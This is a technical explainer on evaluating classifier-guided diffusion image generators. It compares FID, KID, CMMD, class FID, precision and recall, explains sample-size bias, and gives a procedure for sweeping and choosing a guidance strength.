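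An extractor may also be unsuited to the kind of image. *M3-Score* tested how well features from different extractors could distinguish individual real brain scans from generated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Inception reached 0.555, CLIP 0.582 and a network trained on radiology images 0.819. A set-level distance may still detect an average shift that is too small to help classify single images. But CMMD also ranked two of the comparison sets, CT scans and images from a weak MRI generator, in the wrong order, while FID ranked them correctly. Specialised training doesn't reliably solve this problem, since an earlier study cited in *M3-Score* found that ImageNet extractors agreed with medical experts better than some extractors trained on medical images.

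### The original evidence for CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues based their case for CMMD mainly on Muse, a Google text-to-image model that refines its pictures over several rounds. They compared the full model with a version stopped early, which ran 20 of the 24 rounds at low resolution and 3 of the 8 at high resolution. Both used the same random seeds and the same 1,633 prompts. Three people chose the better picture in each pair, and a model won the pair if at least two of them preferred its picture.

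| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower distances are better, so FID and KID both favoured the model that people liked less. This shows that FID can be badly wrong about a difference that people see easily. It is weaker evidence that CMMD is generally right, because it is a single comparison between two versions of one model, and FID favoured every early-stopped version measured. The distances also came from COCO captions, not the prompts the raters saw.

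KID uses the same kind of distance as CMMD, an MMD, but keeps Inception's features. It failed, so replacing the Fréchet distance with an MMD was not enough. Since CMMD's kernel is nearly linear, its success here probably comes more from CLIP's features than from the kernel.

In another experiment, the researchers damaged the images by encoding each one as a grid of codes with a network called VQGAN, replacing some of the codes at random and decoding the result. When each code had a 20% chance of being replaced, the images were visibly worse. CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190, as it should, but FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02, wrongly indicating an improvement. FID also improved when COCO photographs were damaged in this way at low levels of distortion. According to earlier research that they cite, ordinary blur and noise do not cause this error.

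CMMD improved over Muse's eight high-resolution generation rounds, while FID got worse. For Stable Diffusion, both measures improved during the noisy early steps, but FID got worse over the last two of 100 steps while CMMD kept improving.

CMMD also needed fewer images. In an evaluation of Stable Diffusion with samples of different sizes, FID took more than 20,000 images to stabilize, while CMMD was consistent even for small samples. FID requires estimating a covariance matrix with about four million entries, and estimates from small samples are poor. This may be CMMD's most useful advantage for someone comparing many guidance strengths.

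### Later tests of CMMD

Later comparisons with human ratings are less favourable. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranked image sources by several measures and compared the rankings with people's. *APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test, grouping the images both by generator and by human rating. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

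| Measure | Jia: AGIQA, 6 models | Jia: HPDv3, 9 models and real images | Gallegati: AGIQA, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| KID | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| CMMD | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DINOv2 Fréchet distance | 0.66 | 0.78 | not tested |

FID does better than CMMD in the first two columns and clearly worse in the third, although the first and third use the same collection of AI-generated images. With only six models, neither 0.77 nor 0.66 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the first column is weak evidence about which measure is better. In the HPDv3 test, CMMD was 0.049 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.050 for real images, although people rated the real images far higher. FID correctly ranked the real images first.

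Gallegati and colleagues also tested whether each measure could detect damage such as blur, noise and compression in six collections of images. CMMD detected 96.7% of cases and FID 87.2%. But their version of CMMD seems to differ from the original. It averaged 1.62 between random samples of the same COCO photographs, where an unbiased estimator should average zero. Comparing images with themselves would add some bias, but at most 0.08 with 500 or more vectors of length 1 per set. Most likely, they also did not scale the vectors to length 1. If so, the kernel was much narrower relative to the data, and the high detection rate may not apply to standard CMMD.

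Published CMMD scores may not be comparable, because a score of 0.7 from one program may mean something quite different from 0.7 in another. People should compare settings only with scores from the same code.

Napolitano and Nguyen argue that CMMD neglects texture because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which rarely mention fine detail. They sorted 480 AI-generated pictures into groups of 20 by how realistic people had rated them, on a scale from 0 to 100. CMMD separated the groups rated below about 60 reasonably well, but not the more realistic ones. The groups were small, and Napolitano and Nguyen were promoting their own texture-based measure, but the weakness is plausible and would matter for guided images whose only fault is a faint pattern.

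Their other main example is less convincing. They compared real street scenes with computer-rendered copies of similar scenes and with real photographs of cars in other settings. CMMD was lower for the rendered scenes (0.494) than for the car photographs (0.517), which they count as an error because the photographs are real. But CMMD measures how well two sets match, and pictures of parked cars match street scenes poorly even when they are real. Someone who wants realistic street scenes could reasonably prefer the rendered set in some respects and the photographs in others.

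FID and CMMD fail in different ways, and computing both adds little work once the images exist. The evidence does not justify replacing FID with CMMD everywhere. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, gives FID, the DINOv2 distance and CMMD for 30,000 captions.

### Precision and recall

A single distance doesn't show whether generated images are unrealistic or lack variety. Low precision indicates the first problem, and low recall indicates the second. To compute precision, each real feature vector is given a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated vectors that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real vectors that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated vectors.

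However, the balls can be too large. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of points that form clearly different pentagons. Precision and recall are both perfect, and the Fréchet distance is zero because the means and covariances match. They also added increasing noise to an encoded version of 5,000 photographs. The pictures became visibly worse, but precision stayed at 1.00. This test was especially easy to pass because the reference set contained the undamaged originals, so each damaged picture only had to stay within the ball around its own original.

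They propose a Chamfer distance, which measures the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one and, as a check on variety, the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. In the same experiment, the first average rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0.

Recall can rise when a generated set loses variety, as *M3-Score* found by removing more and more kinds of image from one. With fewer generated images, the distances between neighbours grew, and so did the balls around them. Coverage, a related measure, draws the balls around the real images instead and counts how many contain a generated one. It fell as variety was lost, so it is the safer choice for detecting missing kinds of corgi.

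Lee and Kim also break FID down by direction in feature space. They treat the real and generated features as two Gaussians and calculate how far the real features would have to move in each direction to match the generated ones. The average squared movements, added over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal the FID. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, the FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. They linked this direction to simple compositions, because the generated pictures tended to show a single subject where COCO shows cluttered scenes.

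This explained why using more sampling steps raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but also raised FID. Two-thirds of the FID increase lay along the same direction, as the pictures became simpler and less like COCO. With guided images, the same breakdown could show whether a rising FID comes from strange textures or from something less worrying, such as plainer backgrounds.

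## Choosing the reference images and how many to generate

FID and CMMD measure how far the generated images are from whichever real images the user supplies. Someone who wants corgis could supply all of ImageNet or only its corgi photographs, and this choice can reverse the ranking of guidance strengths. FID also comes out too high when either the real or the generated set is small.

### Whole-dataset FID and class FID

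Suppose the real collection in the corgi example is half corgis, with u drawn from N(1, 1), and half other dogs, with u drawn from N(−1, 1). Across the whole collection, u has mean 0 and variance 2, and the texture v is zero in every photograph. The table gives the squared Fréchet distance for three sets of generated pictures.

| Generated pictures | Distance from the whole collection | Distance from real corgis |
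|---|---|---|
| No guidance: u from N(0, 1), v = 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Successful guidance: u from N(1, 1), v = 0 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Harmful guidance: u from N(0, 1), v = 1 | 1.17 | 2 |

Perfect corgis and textured non-corgis are equally far from the whole collection, and both are farther from it than images generated without guidance. The perfect corgis are far from it because half the collection is other dogs. The distance to real corgis, however, falls when guidance works and rises when it does harm.

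Vaeth and colleagues saw the same divergence when they guided a model towards baseballs. Class FID fell by more than 130 points, while FID against the whole SportBalls collection rose from 54.4 to 69.6. Someone using only whole-dataset FID would have rejected guidance that worked. On the CelebA faces, with a noise-trained classifier, whole-dataset FID rose with guidance strength. Class FID fell until a strength of about 40 and then rose, so only class FID could help in choosing a strength.

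Whole-dataset FID is a reasonable choice when the generated batch covers every class in the same proportions as the real collection, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet tests, because the batch should then be as varied as the reference. However, a generator that always drew cats when asked for corgis and corgis when asked for cats could still get a perfect score. The same applies to CMMD.

### The bird benchmark

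Lee and Lee compared the two kinds of FID on large pretrained models in a bird benchmark published in July 2026. They matched 30 ImageNet bird classes, such as goldfinch and hummingbird, to 143 species in a separate collection of bird photographs, with 2 to 20 species per class. Classifier-free guidance steers the model towards the ImageNet class, which it was trained on. The gradient of an external classifier then steers it towards one species, and a different classifier checks the finished pictures.

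At each guidance strength, they generated 64 pictures per species, or 9,152 in total. They computed whole-dataset FID against ImageNet. For class FID, they pooled all 9,152 pictures and compared them with the full bird collection of about 90,000 photographs. The table shows some results for four of the six models. Strength refers only to the species classifier, and its values are not comparable between models.

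| Model and what it predicts | Strength | Accuracy | Whole-dataset FID | Class FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, noise | 0 | 14.1% | 5.5 | 42.8 |
| | 0.1 | 26.7% | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| | 0.5 | 29.6% | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| SiT, velocity | 0 | 13.7% | 5.1 | 41.6 |
| | 1 | 26.6% | 8.2 | 34.7 |
| | 2 | 27.6% | 12.5 | 34.9 |
| PixelFlow, velocity | 0 | 13.6% | 6.3 | 44.1 |
| | 0.5 | 20.5% | 6.5 | 38.1 |
| | 2 | 20.1% | 11.7 | 36.2 |
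| | 5 | 18.1% | 28.2 | 47.7 |
| JiT-H, clean image | 0 | 14.0% | 5.5 | 41.0 |
| | 3 | 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| | 8 | 26.0% | 12.2 | 30.6 |
| | 10 | 26.6% | 14.8 | 31.4 |

DiT at strength 0.1 and JiT-H at strength 3 have almost the same accuracy and whole-dataset FID, but their class FIDs are 38.1 and 32.9. Of this 5.2-point gap, 1.8 points were already present without species guidance, and the other 3.4 appeared under guidance.

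PixelFlow's whole-dataset FID rose all the way, so it could not distinguish the early improvement in class FID from the later damage.

In the full results, PixelFlow's accuracy peaked at guidance strength 0.5, so selecting by accuracy would have avoided its worst pictures, and JiT-H's class FID rose slightly at strength 10. These results contradict Lee and Lee's statements, repeated in the earlier discussion of these models, that accuracy rose with guidance strength for every model and that JiT-H's class FID fell throughout the sweep. DiT is a better example of accuracy favouring worse pictures, because its accuracy was highest at strength 0.5, where many of its pictures of a species shared the same pose, framing and dark background.

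Precision and recall, computed from DINOv2 features, also suggest that DiT loses variety. It had the highest precision of any model, 0.24 at a strength of 0.05, but its recall never exceeded about 0.49. At a strength of 0.5, its precision was 0.19 and its recall about 0.45. JiT-H had lower precision, below 0.2, but its recall reached 0.59. Part of DiT's failure therefore seems to be that it repeats itself. The benchmark doesn't show how many of DiT's pictures fool the classifier with an adversarial texture.

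However, recall does not explain all the differences in class FID. JiT-B, a much smaller version of JiT-H, had a recall of only 0.37, yet its best class FID was 31.3, compared with 36.7 for DiT. PixelFlow's class FID rose by 11.5 points between strengths 2 and 5, but over the whole sweep its precision fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 and its recall barely changed. Precision and recall alone would not have revealed most of that damage.

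### Where class FID chooses badly

Lee and Lee suggest that guidance is working if whole-dataset FID rises while class FID falls, and doing harm if both rise. By this rule, DiT was still improving between strengths 0.1 and 0.5, because its class FID fell from 38.1 to 36.7, even though the variety of its images was collapsing. JiT-H's class FID was lowest at strength 8, where Lee and Lee describe pictures that had lost fine detail and were posterised, with smooth shading reduced to flat patches of colour. Choosing by class FID alone would have selected a setting that visibly degraded the images for both models.

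The reference photographs may partly explain this result. Those in the bird collection are cropped so that the bird fills at least half of each picture, whereas ImageNet photographs are less tightly framed. Strong guidance could therefore lower class FID just by making the birds larger and the backgrounds plainer. Cropping the generated pictures in the same way before computing class FID would test this explanation.

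Class FID also pools the species, so it would not change if a model swapped two of them, drawing each when the user asked for the other. This matters because the checking classifier never assigned more than 30% of the pictures to the requested species. The reference set also covers 525 species, although the models drew only 143, so even perfect pictures of those 143 would not score zero. Restricting the reference to the requested species would fix this mismatch and still leave more than 18,000 photographs. Class FID would still not detect confusion between species, so it needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

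The benchmark supports the claim that class FID detects differences that accuracy misses, but it is weaker evidence of what causes those differences. JiT-H is larger than DiT and works directly on pixels, while DiT works on a compressed version of the image. DiT and SiT are the most closely matched pair, since they have the same architecture and size and work in the same compressed space. At matched accuracy, DiT's class FID was 38.1 and SiT's was 34.7. Size alone is unlikely to explain JiT-H's advantage, because JiT-B also beat DiT with a fifth of its parameters. JiT-H also had the lowest class FIDs with two other guidance methods and on 34 species of butterfly.

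### Why small samples raise FID

If two separate batches of n real corgi pictures are both drawn from N(1, 1), the true distance between them is zero, but their sample means and standard deviations will differ slightly by chance. The expected squared difference is about 2/n for the means and 1/n for the standard deviations, so the measured squared distance averages about 3/n, or 0.03 with 100 pictures in each batch. The errors can't cancel because the formula squares them.

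These chance differences add up across FID's 2,048 features. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) measured the combined effect by comparing separate sets of real CIFAR-10 images.

| Images in each set | FID between two sets of real images |
|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 |

With 2,000 or more images, the FID is close to 49,000 divided by the number of images. This rule fails when there are far fewer images than features. At 200 images, it predicts about 245, twice the measured value. In the guidance papers from Lee and Lee's survey that used about 2,000 images or fewer, sample size alone may have added 24 points or more to FID.

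Repeating the measurement with new images does not reveal this bias. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026; a different Chen) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for Gaussian features, the bias can grow as fast as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of samples, while the random variation between estimates is much smaller. In one simulation with 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5, but the estimates averaged 37.9 over 50 trials, with a standard deviation of only 0.014.

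*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the bias depends on the generator, so using the same number of images does not fully remove it from the comparison between guidance strengths. In the corgi example, if the generated pictures have half the standard deviation of the real ones, the generated batch contributes about 0.5/n of bias instead of 1.5/n. Strong guidance usually reduces variety, so it gains an unfair advantage when the batches are small.

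Chen found signs of this in real features. With 2,500 images in each set, moving one set's features 10% closer to their average lowered FID from 19.50 to 19.43, even though this made the two distributions less alike. The error was larger with 200 images and features reduced to 128 dimensions. In 100 comparisons between a mild and a severe loss of variety, FID ranked the severe loss as worse only 27 times. More images usually help, but Chen and colleagues cite a constructed example in which FID consistently ranks two distributions in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples.

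This bias may slightly affect the bird results. If bird photographs behave like Chen's CIFAR images and each set contributes half of the bias, sample size adds about 3 points to each class FID. DiT's class FID improved by 1.4 points between strengths 0.1 and 0.5, and the falling variety of its images could account for some of that improvement.

### Correcting for the number of images

Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to estimate what FID would be with infinitely many images. *ArtFID* (2022), a paper on evaluating artistic style transfer, sets out the steps:

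1. Compute FID several times, using evenly spaced numbers of images from 5,000 up to the full set.
2. Plot each FID against 1 divided by the number of images.
3. Fit a straight line and read off its value at zero.

A line through Chen's results for 2,000 and 25,000 images gives 0.05, close to the true value of zero. The method fails when the relationship is noticeably curved. In the simulation with a true distance of 5, the straight line gave −9.1, which is impossible for a distance. Adding a second term to allow for the curve gave 6.9. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet generators, their curved version was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight-line method was with 50,000.

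A few precautions matter more than the exact correction when choosing a guidance strength. The user should generate the same number of images at every strength and compare each set with the same real photographs. Using the same starting noise each time also removes some random variation.

The user also needs a baseline from real images. To get one, they can set aside as many real photographs as there are generated images and compute their distance from the remaining photographs, which also serve as the reference set for the generated images. In one of Chen's tests, with 450 images from ten ImageNet classes, the generator BigGAN-deep scored between 89 and 102, which would look terrible without the baseline of 70.3 for real photographs. In another, with 200 images, a diffusion model scored 130.8 and real photographs 121.0. Subtracting the baseline gives only a rough estimate of how much of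 the distance comes from the generator, because the bias also depends on how varied the generator's images are.

Repeated seeds show whether a small difference could be due to chance. Lee and Lee used one seed per setting. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, generated about 7,000 chest X-rays with each of three seeds. FID had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the seeds. If bird pictures vary about as much, the gap of 5.2 points between DiT and JiT-H is much too large to be due to chance. Differences of a few tenths of a point are less certain. Retraining the X-ray model changed FID by about 3 points, so comparing types of model, rather than settings of one model, requires several trained copies of each.

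### Classes with few real photographs

An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images, and a rare medical group may have fewer than a hundred. Generating more images reduces only part of the bias, because the reference set is still small. In Ibrahim and colleagues' X-ray data, the real images contributed about 1.5 times as much bias as the generated ones.

In one test, FID rose as samples from the same groups of patients got smaller. The features came from a network trained on radiology images. Compared with samples of 600, FID was 12.3% higher with 150 images and 25.1% higher with 60. KID, which has an unbiased estimator, stayed almost level on the same images. Extrapolating FID helped less than it does with large samples. From 150 images, it closed only 36% of the gap to the value for the full group.

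Comparisons within a group were much more reliable. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared several generators on the same group with the same number of images, correcting FID for sample size changed which generator scored best in at most one of 42 groups. The same generator had the best KID and the best FID in 38 of them. So it is usually safe to compare guidance strengths within one small class, provided each is scored on the same number of images.

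Scores can't be safely compared between classes. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, patient groups left out of training scored about 13% better than well-represented groups, even with matched sample sizes. The researchers do not conclude that the model drew unfamiliar patients better. The real images of a rare group may be more alike, which makes them easier to match. Scores differed even more between classes in Chen's results for DiT on six ImageNet classes, with 500 images each. At the best of four classifier-free guidance strengths, FID was 20.2 for one class and 76.4 for another.

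For a small class, KID or CMMD is a better main measure than FID, because their estimators do not favour a setting merely for having less variety. FID was lowest at a guidance weight of 2 for all six of Chen's classes, but for two of them KID was lowest at 1, which means no extra guidance. KID and CMMD still vary by chance when there are few images, so the comparison needs to be repeated with different seeds. Repeating it on random subsets of the real photographs would also show whether the result depends on a handful of them. If it does, the user can pool several related classes, as Lee and Lee did, and use a checking classifier to look for confusion between those classes.

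## Sweeping the guidance strength and picking a setting

Once a user has a checking classifier, a distance measure and a set of reference photographs, they can compare guidance strengths by running a sweep. A sweep generates and scores images at many strengths.

### The procedure

1. Fix the sampler, the number of sampling steps, the number of images per strength and the random seeds. Keep some other seeds back for step 7.
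2. Choose one distance as the main measure and set a minimum target-class accuracy.
3. Generate images at a range of strengths, including zero.
4. Measure accuracy and distance at each strength and plot one against the other.
5. Discard every strength that another strength beats on both.
6. Among the strengths that reach the minimum accuracy, choose the one with the lowest distance.
7. Test that strength and its closest rivals again with the reserved seeds and a second feature extractor, and look at a random sample of the images.

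The sampler has to be chosen before the guidance strength because the best strength depends on it. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, tested classifier-free guidance applied only during the middle part of sampling. FID was lowest at a weight of 2.8 when the sampler added fresh noise at every step, and at 2.2 when it did not. The best starting and stopping points for the guidance changed too.

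Including a strength of zero shows how much the classifier contributes and whether guidance brings the images closer to the real ones. Doubling the strength each time covers a wide range with few settings, and the user can then test values near the best one. If the strongest setting gives the lowest distance, the sweep did not go high enough.

The minimum accuracy needs to be set in advance, because someone who has seen the results can choose a minimum that justifies their favourite setting. It should not exceed the checking classifier's accuracy on real photographs, since a higher minimum would require images that are easier to classify than real ones. How far below that it can go depends on the use. An illustrator, who can throw failed images away, can accept a lower minimum than someone making labelled training data, who needs few wrong labels.

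Sometimes no guidance strength reaches the minimum accuracy. In Lee and Lee's bird benchmark, for example, the checking classifier never assigned more than 30% of the pictures to the requested species. Once accuracy has stopped rising, stronger guidance is unlikely to help, and the user needs a better guiding classifier or a different method.

Step 5 never changes the final choice. If one strength beats another on both measures, it meets any accuracy minimum that the other meets and has a lower distance. But discarding the strengths that are worse on both measures leaves a short list that shows the user how much the distance rises with each gain in accuracy.

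### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose someone is guiding a generator towards corgis, the checking classifier recognises 85% of real corgi photographs, and the minimum accuracy is 75%. The main measure is class FID, and the second is CMMD.

| Guidance strength | Accuracy | Class FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 61.0 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 42% | 44.2 | 0.94 |
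| 2 | 68% | 35.1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 81% | 31.4 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 90% | 33.0 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 97% | 41.7 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 95% | 58.9 | 1.12 |

FID is lowest at strength 4. Selecting by accuracy would give strength 16, where accuracy is 12 points higher than on real photographs and FID is 10.3 points higher than at strength 4.

Strength 4 beats 0, 1 and 2 on both accuracy and FID, and 16 beats 32 on both, which leaves 4, 8 and 16. Going from 4 to 8 raises accuracy by 9 points and FID by 1.6, while going from 8 to 16 raises accuracy by another 7 points but FID by 8.7. All three strengths reach the 75% minimum accuracy, so the procedure selects 4, which has the lowest FID. With a minimum of 96%, only 16 would have qualified, and FID would not have affected the choice.

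CMMD is lowest at strength 8, though only slightly. The user therefore generates new images at 4 and 8 with the reserved seeds. Suppose class FID is now 31.9 at strength 4 and 32.4 at strength 8. The gap has shrunk from 1.6 to 0.5, so the two strengths are nearly tied, and the user should choose between them by looking at the images.

For that comparison, the user should draw the images at random, mix the two sets together and hide which strength produced each image. Adding some real photographs gives a standard to judge against. Faults to look for include repeated poses, oversaturated colours and missing backgrounds. The comparison can change which strength is chosen, as it would have for DiT and JiT-H in the bird benchmark.

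Accuracy and distance do not always conflict, especially when comparing different methods. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, steer an unconditional model without using classifier gradients during sampling. They add precomputed corrections, first to the noisy image and later to the network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 96.6% accuracy with an FID of 41.4. Guidance with a noise-trained classifier reached 86.0% and 41.9, and TFG, the training-free method described earlier, reached 77.1% and 73.9. The new method beats the other two on both measures, so it would be the better choice at any minimum accuracy that either of them could meet.

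### Different measures, different best strengths

Ho and Salimans ran an early sweep of this kind for classifier-free guidance in 2022. They generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures at each weight from 0 to 4 and computed FID and the Inception Score. These are some of their results at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps:

| Weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
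| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.3, and at a weight of 1 it was already worse than with no guidance. The Inception Score was still rising at 4, the strongest setting Ho and Salimans tried. At 64 by 64 pixels, FID was lowest at a weight of 0.1 and the Inception Score was again highest at 4. Choosing by the Inception Score instead of FID would therefore mean using at least 13 times as much guidance at the larger image size and 40 times as much at the smaller one. Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided samples, such as those at a weight of 3, had saturated colours.

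Ho and Salimans also used these results to answer the suspicion that guidance improves such scores only by attacking a classifier, since classifier-free guidance never computes a classifier's gradient. One objection is that the method may contain an implicit classifier. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x | y)/p(x) acts as one, and if the model's two noise predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to that classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans reply that real predictions come from unconstrained networks, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

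This reply is right about exact gradients, but a good network's predictions could still come close to an exact gradient. The stronger point is that a classifier hidden inside the diffusion model is a different network from Inception, which does the scoring, so Inception's gradient played no part in making the pictures. The Inception Score is still not a safe way to choose a weight, because it rose from 298 to 421 while FID nearly tripled. A score can therefore reward unrepresentative images even when no attack produced them.

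Later papers found that different distances between sets of images also lead to different guidance settings. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (Vasconcelos, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) compared FID, the DINOv2 Fréchet distance and CMMD on 30,000 images generated from COCO captions. As guidance increased, FID reached its minimum first, then the DINOv2 distance, then CMMD. The three minima were far apart, and the order was the same for the paper's other models. CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was best at even stronger guidance.

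They then looked at the pictures at each minimum:

- At the FID minimum, colours and textures were natural, but objects and their parts often had unrealistic shapes.
- At the DINOv2 minimum, both the colours and the shapes looked natural.
- At the CMMD minimum, the pictures were beginning to look oversaturated and too sharp.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that images with bad shapes can still get good FID scores because ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. They took the weight at the DINOv2 minimum as the lowest reasonable one and the weight at the CMMD minimum as the highest, then picked a value in between that suited all the models in a comparison. The chosen weight was 1.75 for their 64-by-64-pixel models and 4.0 for their 512-by-512-pixel ones. They aimed to match human perception and did not consider adversarial images. They based their descriptions of the pictures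 on their own impressions, not on the judgements of outside raters.

The guidance strength that minimizes CMMD may be especially high for these models. They take their text input partly from a CLIP encoder, and CMMD also uses CLIP, though a different version. Stronger guidance towards CLIP's encoding of the caption could therefore bring the images closer to real ones in CLIP's features without making them look more real.

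Koulischer and colleagues found the same gap between FID and the DINOv2 distance for a model trained on ImageNet. FID was lowest at a guidance weight of 1.4 and the DINOv2 distance at 2.1 or 2.3, depending on the sampler. A weight of 1 means no extra guidance on their scale, so these weights equal 0.4 and 1.1 or 1.3 on Ho and Salimans's scale. The DINOv2 distance was therefore lowest with about three times as much guidance as FID. Both distances use the Fréchet formula, so the difference comes from the feature extractors. Koulischer and colleagues warn that reporting only one of the two may give an incomplete evaluation.

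When guidance acted only in the middle of sampling, the two measures also gave different best start times. For the sampler that adds fresh noise, the best weights were almost the same, 2.8 by FID and 2.9 by the DINOv2 distance. But FID was lowest when guidance began at a noise level of 1.6, and the DINOv2 distance was lowest when it began much earlier, at 6.8. The amount of guidance an image receives therefore depends on the timing as well as the weight, so a sweep over weights should keep the timing fixed.

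Vasconcelos and colleagues take a sensible approach when two distances reach their minima at different guidance strengths. The minima mark the ends of a range, and people choose a setting within it by looking at images. If the range is narrow, the choice matters little. A wide range means that the extractors respond to different faults, and the images at each end should show those faults.

People may also want something that none of the distances can measure. Vasconcelos and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model, Vermeer, on 3,000 attractive pictures. Its FID against COCO rose from 17.33 to 24.51 and its CMMD from 0.867 to 1.167. SDXL, a rival model, was closer to COCO by FID, CMMD and the DINOv2 distance, but raters who compared the two on 495 prompts preferred the look of Vermeer's pictures 61.4% of the time. Many of COCO's photographs are not very attractive, and the fine-tuning was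 meant to move the model away from them. A sweep can find the strength that best matches the reference photographs, so someone who wants beautiful pictures needs to choose references that look that way.

### The cost and risk of a large search

Generating the images takes most of the time in a sweep. Vaeth and colleagues reported taking three to seven hours to generate about 50,000 small pictures. At that speed, a sweep of seven guidance strengths, with about 50,000 images at each, would take one graphics card between 21 and 49 hours. Computing a second or third distance on the same images adds little time.

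Computing time grows quickly when the search covers more than one setting. Ten values each of strength, starting point and stopping point make 1,000 combinations. To avoid testing every combination, Koulischer and colleagues searched the strength and the starting point together, then adjusted the stopping point. The search for guiding a model with a weaker version of itself, described earlier, took about 30,000 evaluations. If each had used a new batch of 50,000 images generated at Vaeth and colleagues' speed, one graphics card would have needed between 10 and 24 years.

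A search can save compute by using a few thousand images per setting at first and the full number only for the best few settings. KID or CMMD is better than FID for the first round because FID is biased when computed from few images.

A large search is also more likely to pick a setting that was merely lucky. Suppose all the settings are equally good and each measured FID has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.16, as Ibrahim and colleagues found across seeds for chest X-rays. The best of 7 settings will then appear about 0.22 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 0.52 points better. These errors are too small to explain a gap of several points, but they could easily account for a new method's narrow win, especially if its inventors tried many more settings for it than for competing methods. Reusing the same starting noise for every setting reduces the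 problem because the errors then tend to move together.

Testing the winning setting on new seeds removes this bias, provided the user reports the new score rather than the one from the search. But new seeds do not help if a measure such as FID overlooks a certain kind of distortion. A search over thousands of settings is then more likely to find one that produces it, and that setting will score just as well on new seeds. Only a different feature extractor or a person looking at the images can detect the distortion.

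### Schedules learned by gradient descent

Instead of one strength for the whole of sampling, some researchers learn a separate strength for each step. A sampler with 100 steps then has 100 settings, far too many for a sweep. Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026), in *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*, use gradient descent. Their method, LEEGS, applies to guidance by any loss that measures how badly an image violates a requirement. For guidance towards a class, the loss could be the negative log-probability that a classifier gives to the class. Training repeats four steps:

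1. Generate an image with the current strengths.
2. Add up the loss of the clean-image estimates at every step, including the finished image.
3. Work backwards through the sampling to find how each strength affected the total.
4. Change the strengths slightly to lower the total, and reset any negative ones to zero.

An exact calculation in the third step requires second derivatives of the diffusion network. LEEGS leaves these out, which makes training about four times faster. Thirty training examples were enough, and training a schedule for restoring face photographs took 1.5 to 3 hours on one graphics card.

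LEEGS optimises the guidance loss directly, so it can lower the loss while making the image worse. Barthakur and colleagues saw this in super-resolution, where the sampler restores a sharp photograph from a small, noisy copy. The loss measures how much the result, when shrunk again, differs from the copy. They checked the results with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how far each restored picture is from the original photograph. With 100 sampling steps, the loss fell throughout training, but LPIPS began to worsen partway through.

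The problem was weaker with 50 steps and did not appear with 10 or 25, probably because fewer adjustable strengths leave less room to over-optimise. It also did not appear when the task was to fill in a missing square of the picture.

Barthakur and colleagues describe two remedies. One is early stopping, which means monitoring a measure that the training does not optimise and keeping the schedule from just before that measure gets worse. The other is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared strengths. With 100 steps, a penalty coefficient of 0.0005 removed the late deterioration, while 0.001 was too strong and made the results on new pictures worse. Even with the best penalty, LPIPS on the training pictures stayed higher than it had been just before the unpenalised run deteriorated. Early stopping therefore looks like the better remedy when a suitable measure is available, though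 they did not use it for their main results.

Super-resolution can be measured by comparing each restored picture with its original, but a request for a corgi has no single correct photograph, so measuring class guidance requires comparing sets of images. A user could save the schedule at intervals during training, generate 1,000 pictures with each saved version from the same reserved seeds, and compute CMMD or KID against real photographs. Each check would take about four to eight minutes at Vaeth and colleagues' speed. Because the reserved seeds are used to pick the best version, the final test needs a third set of seeds.

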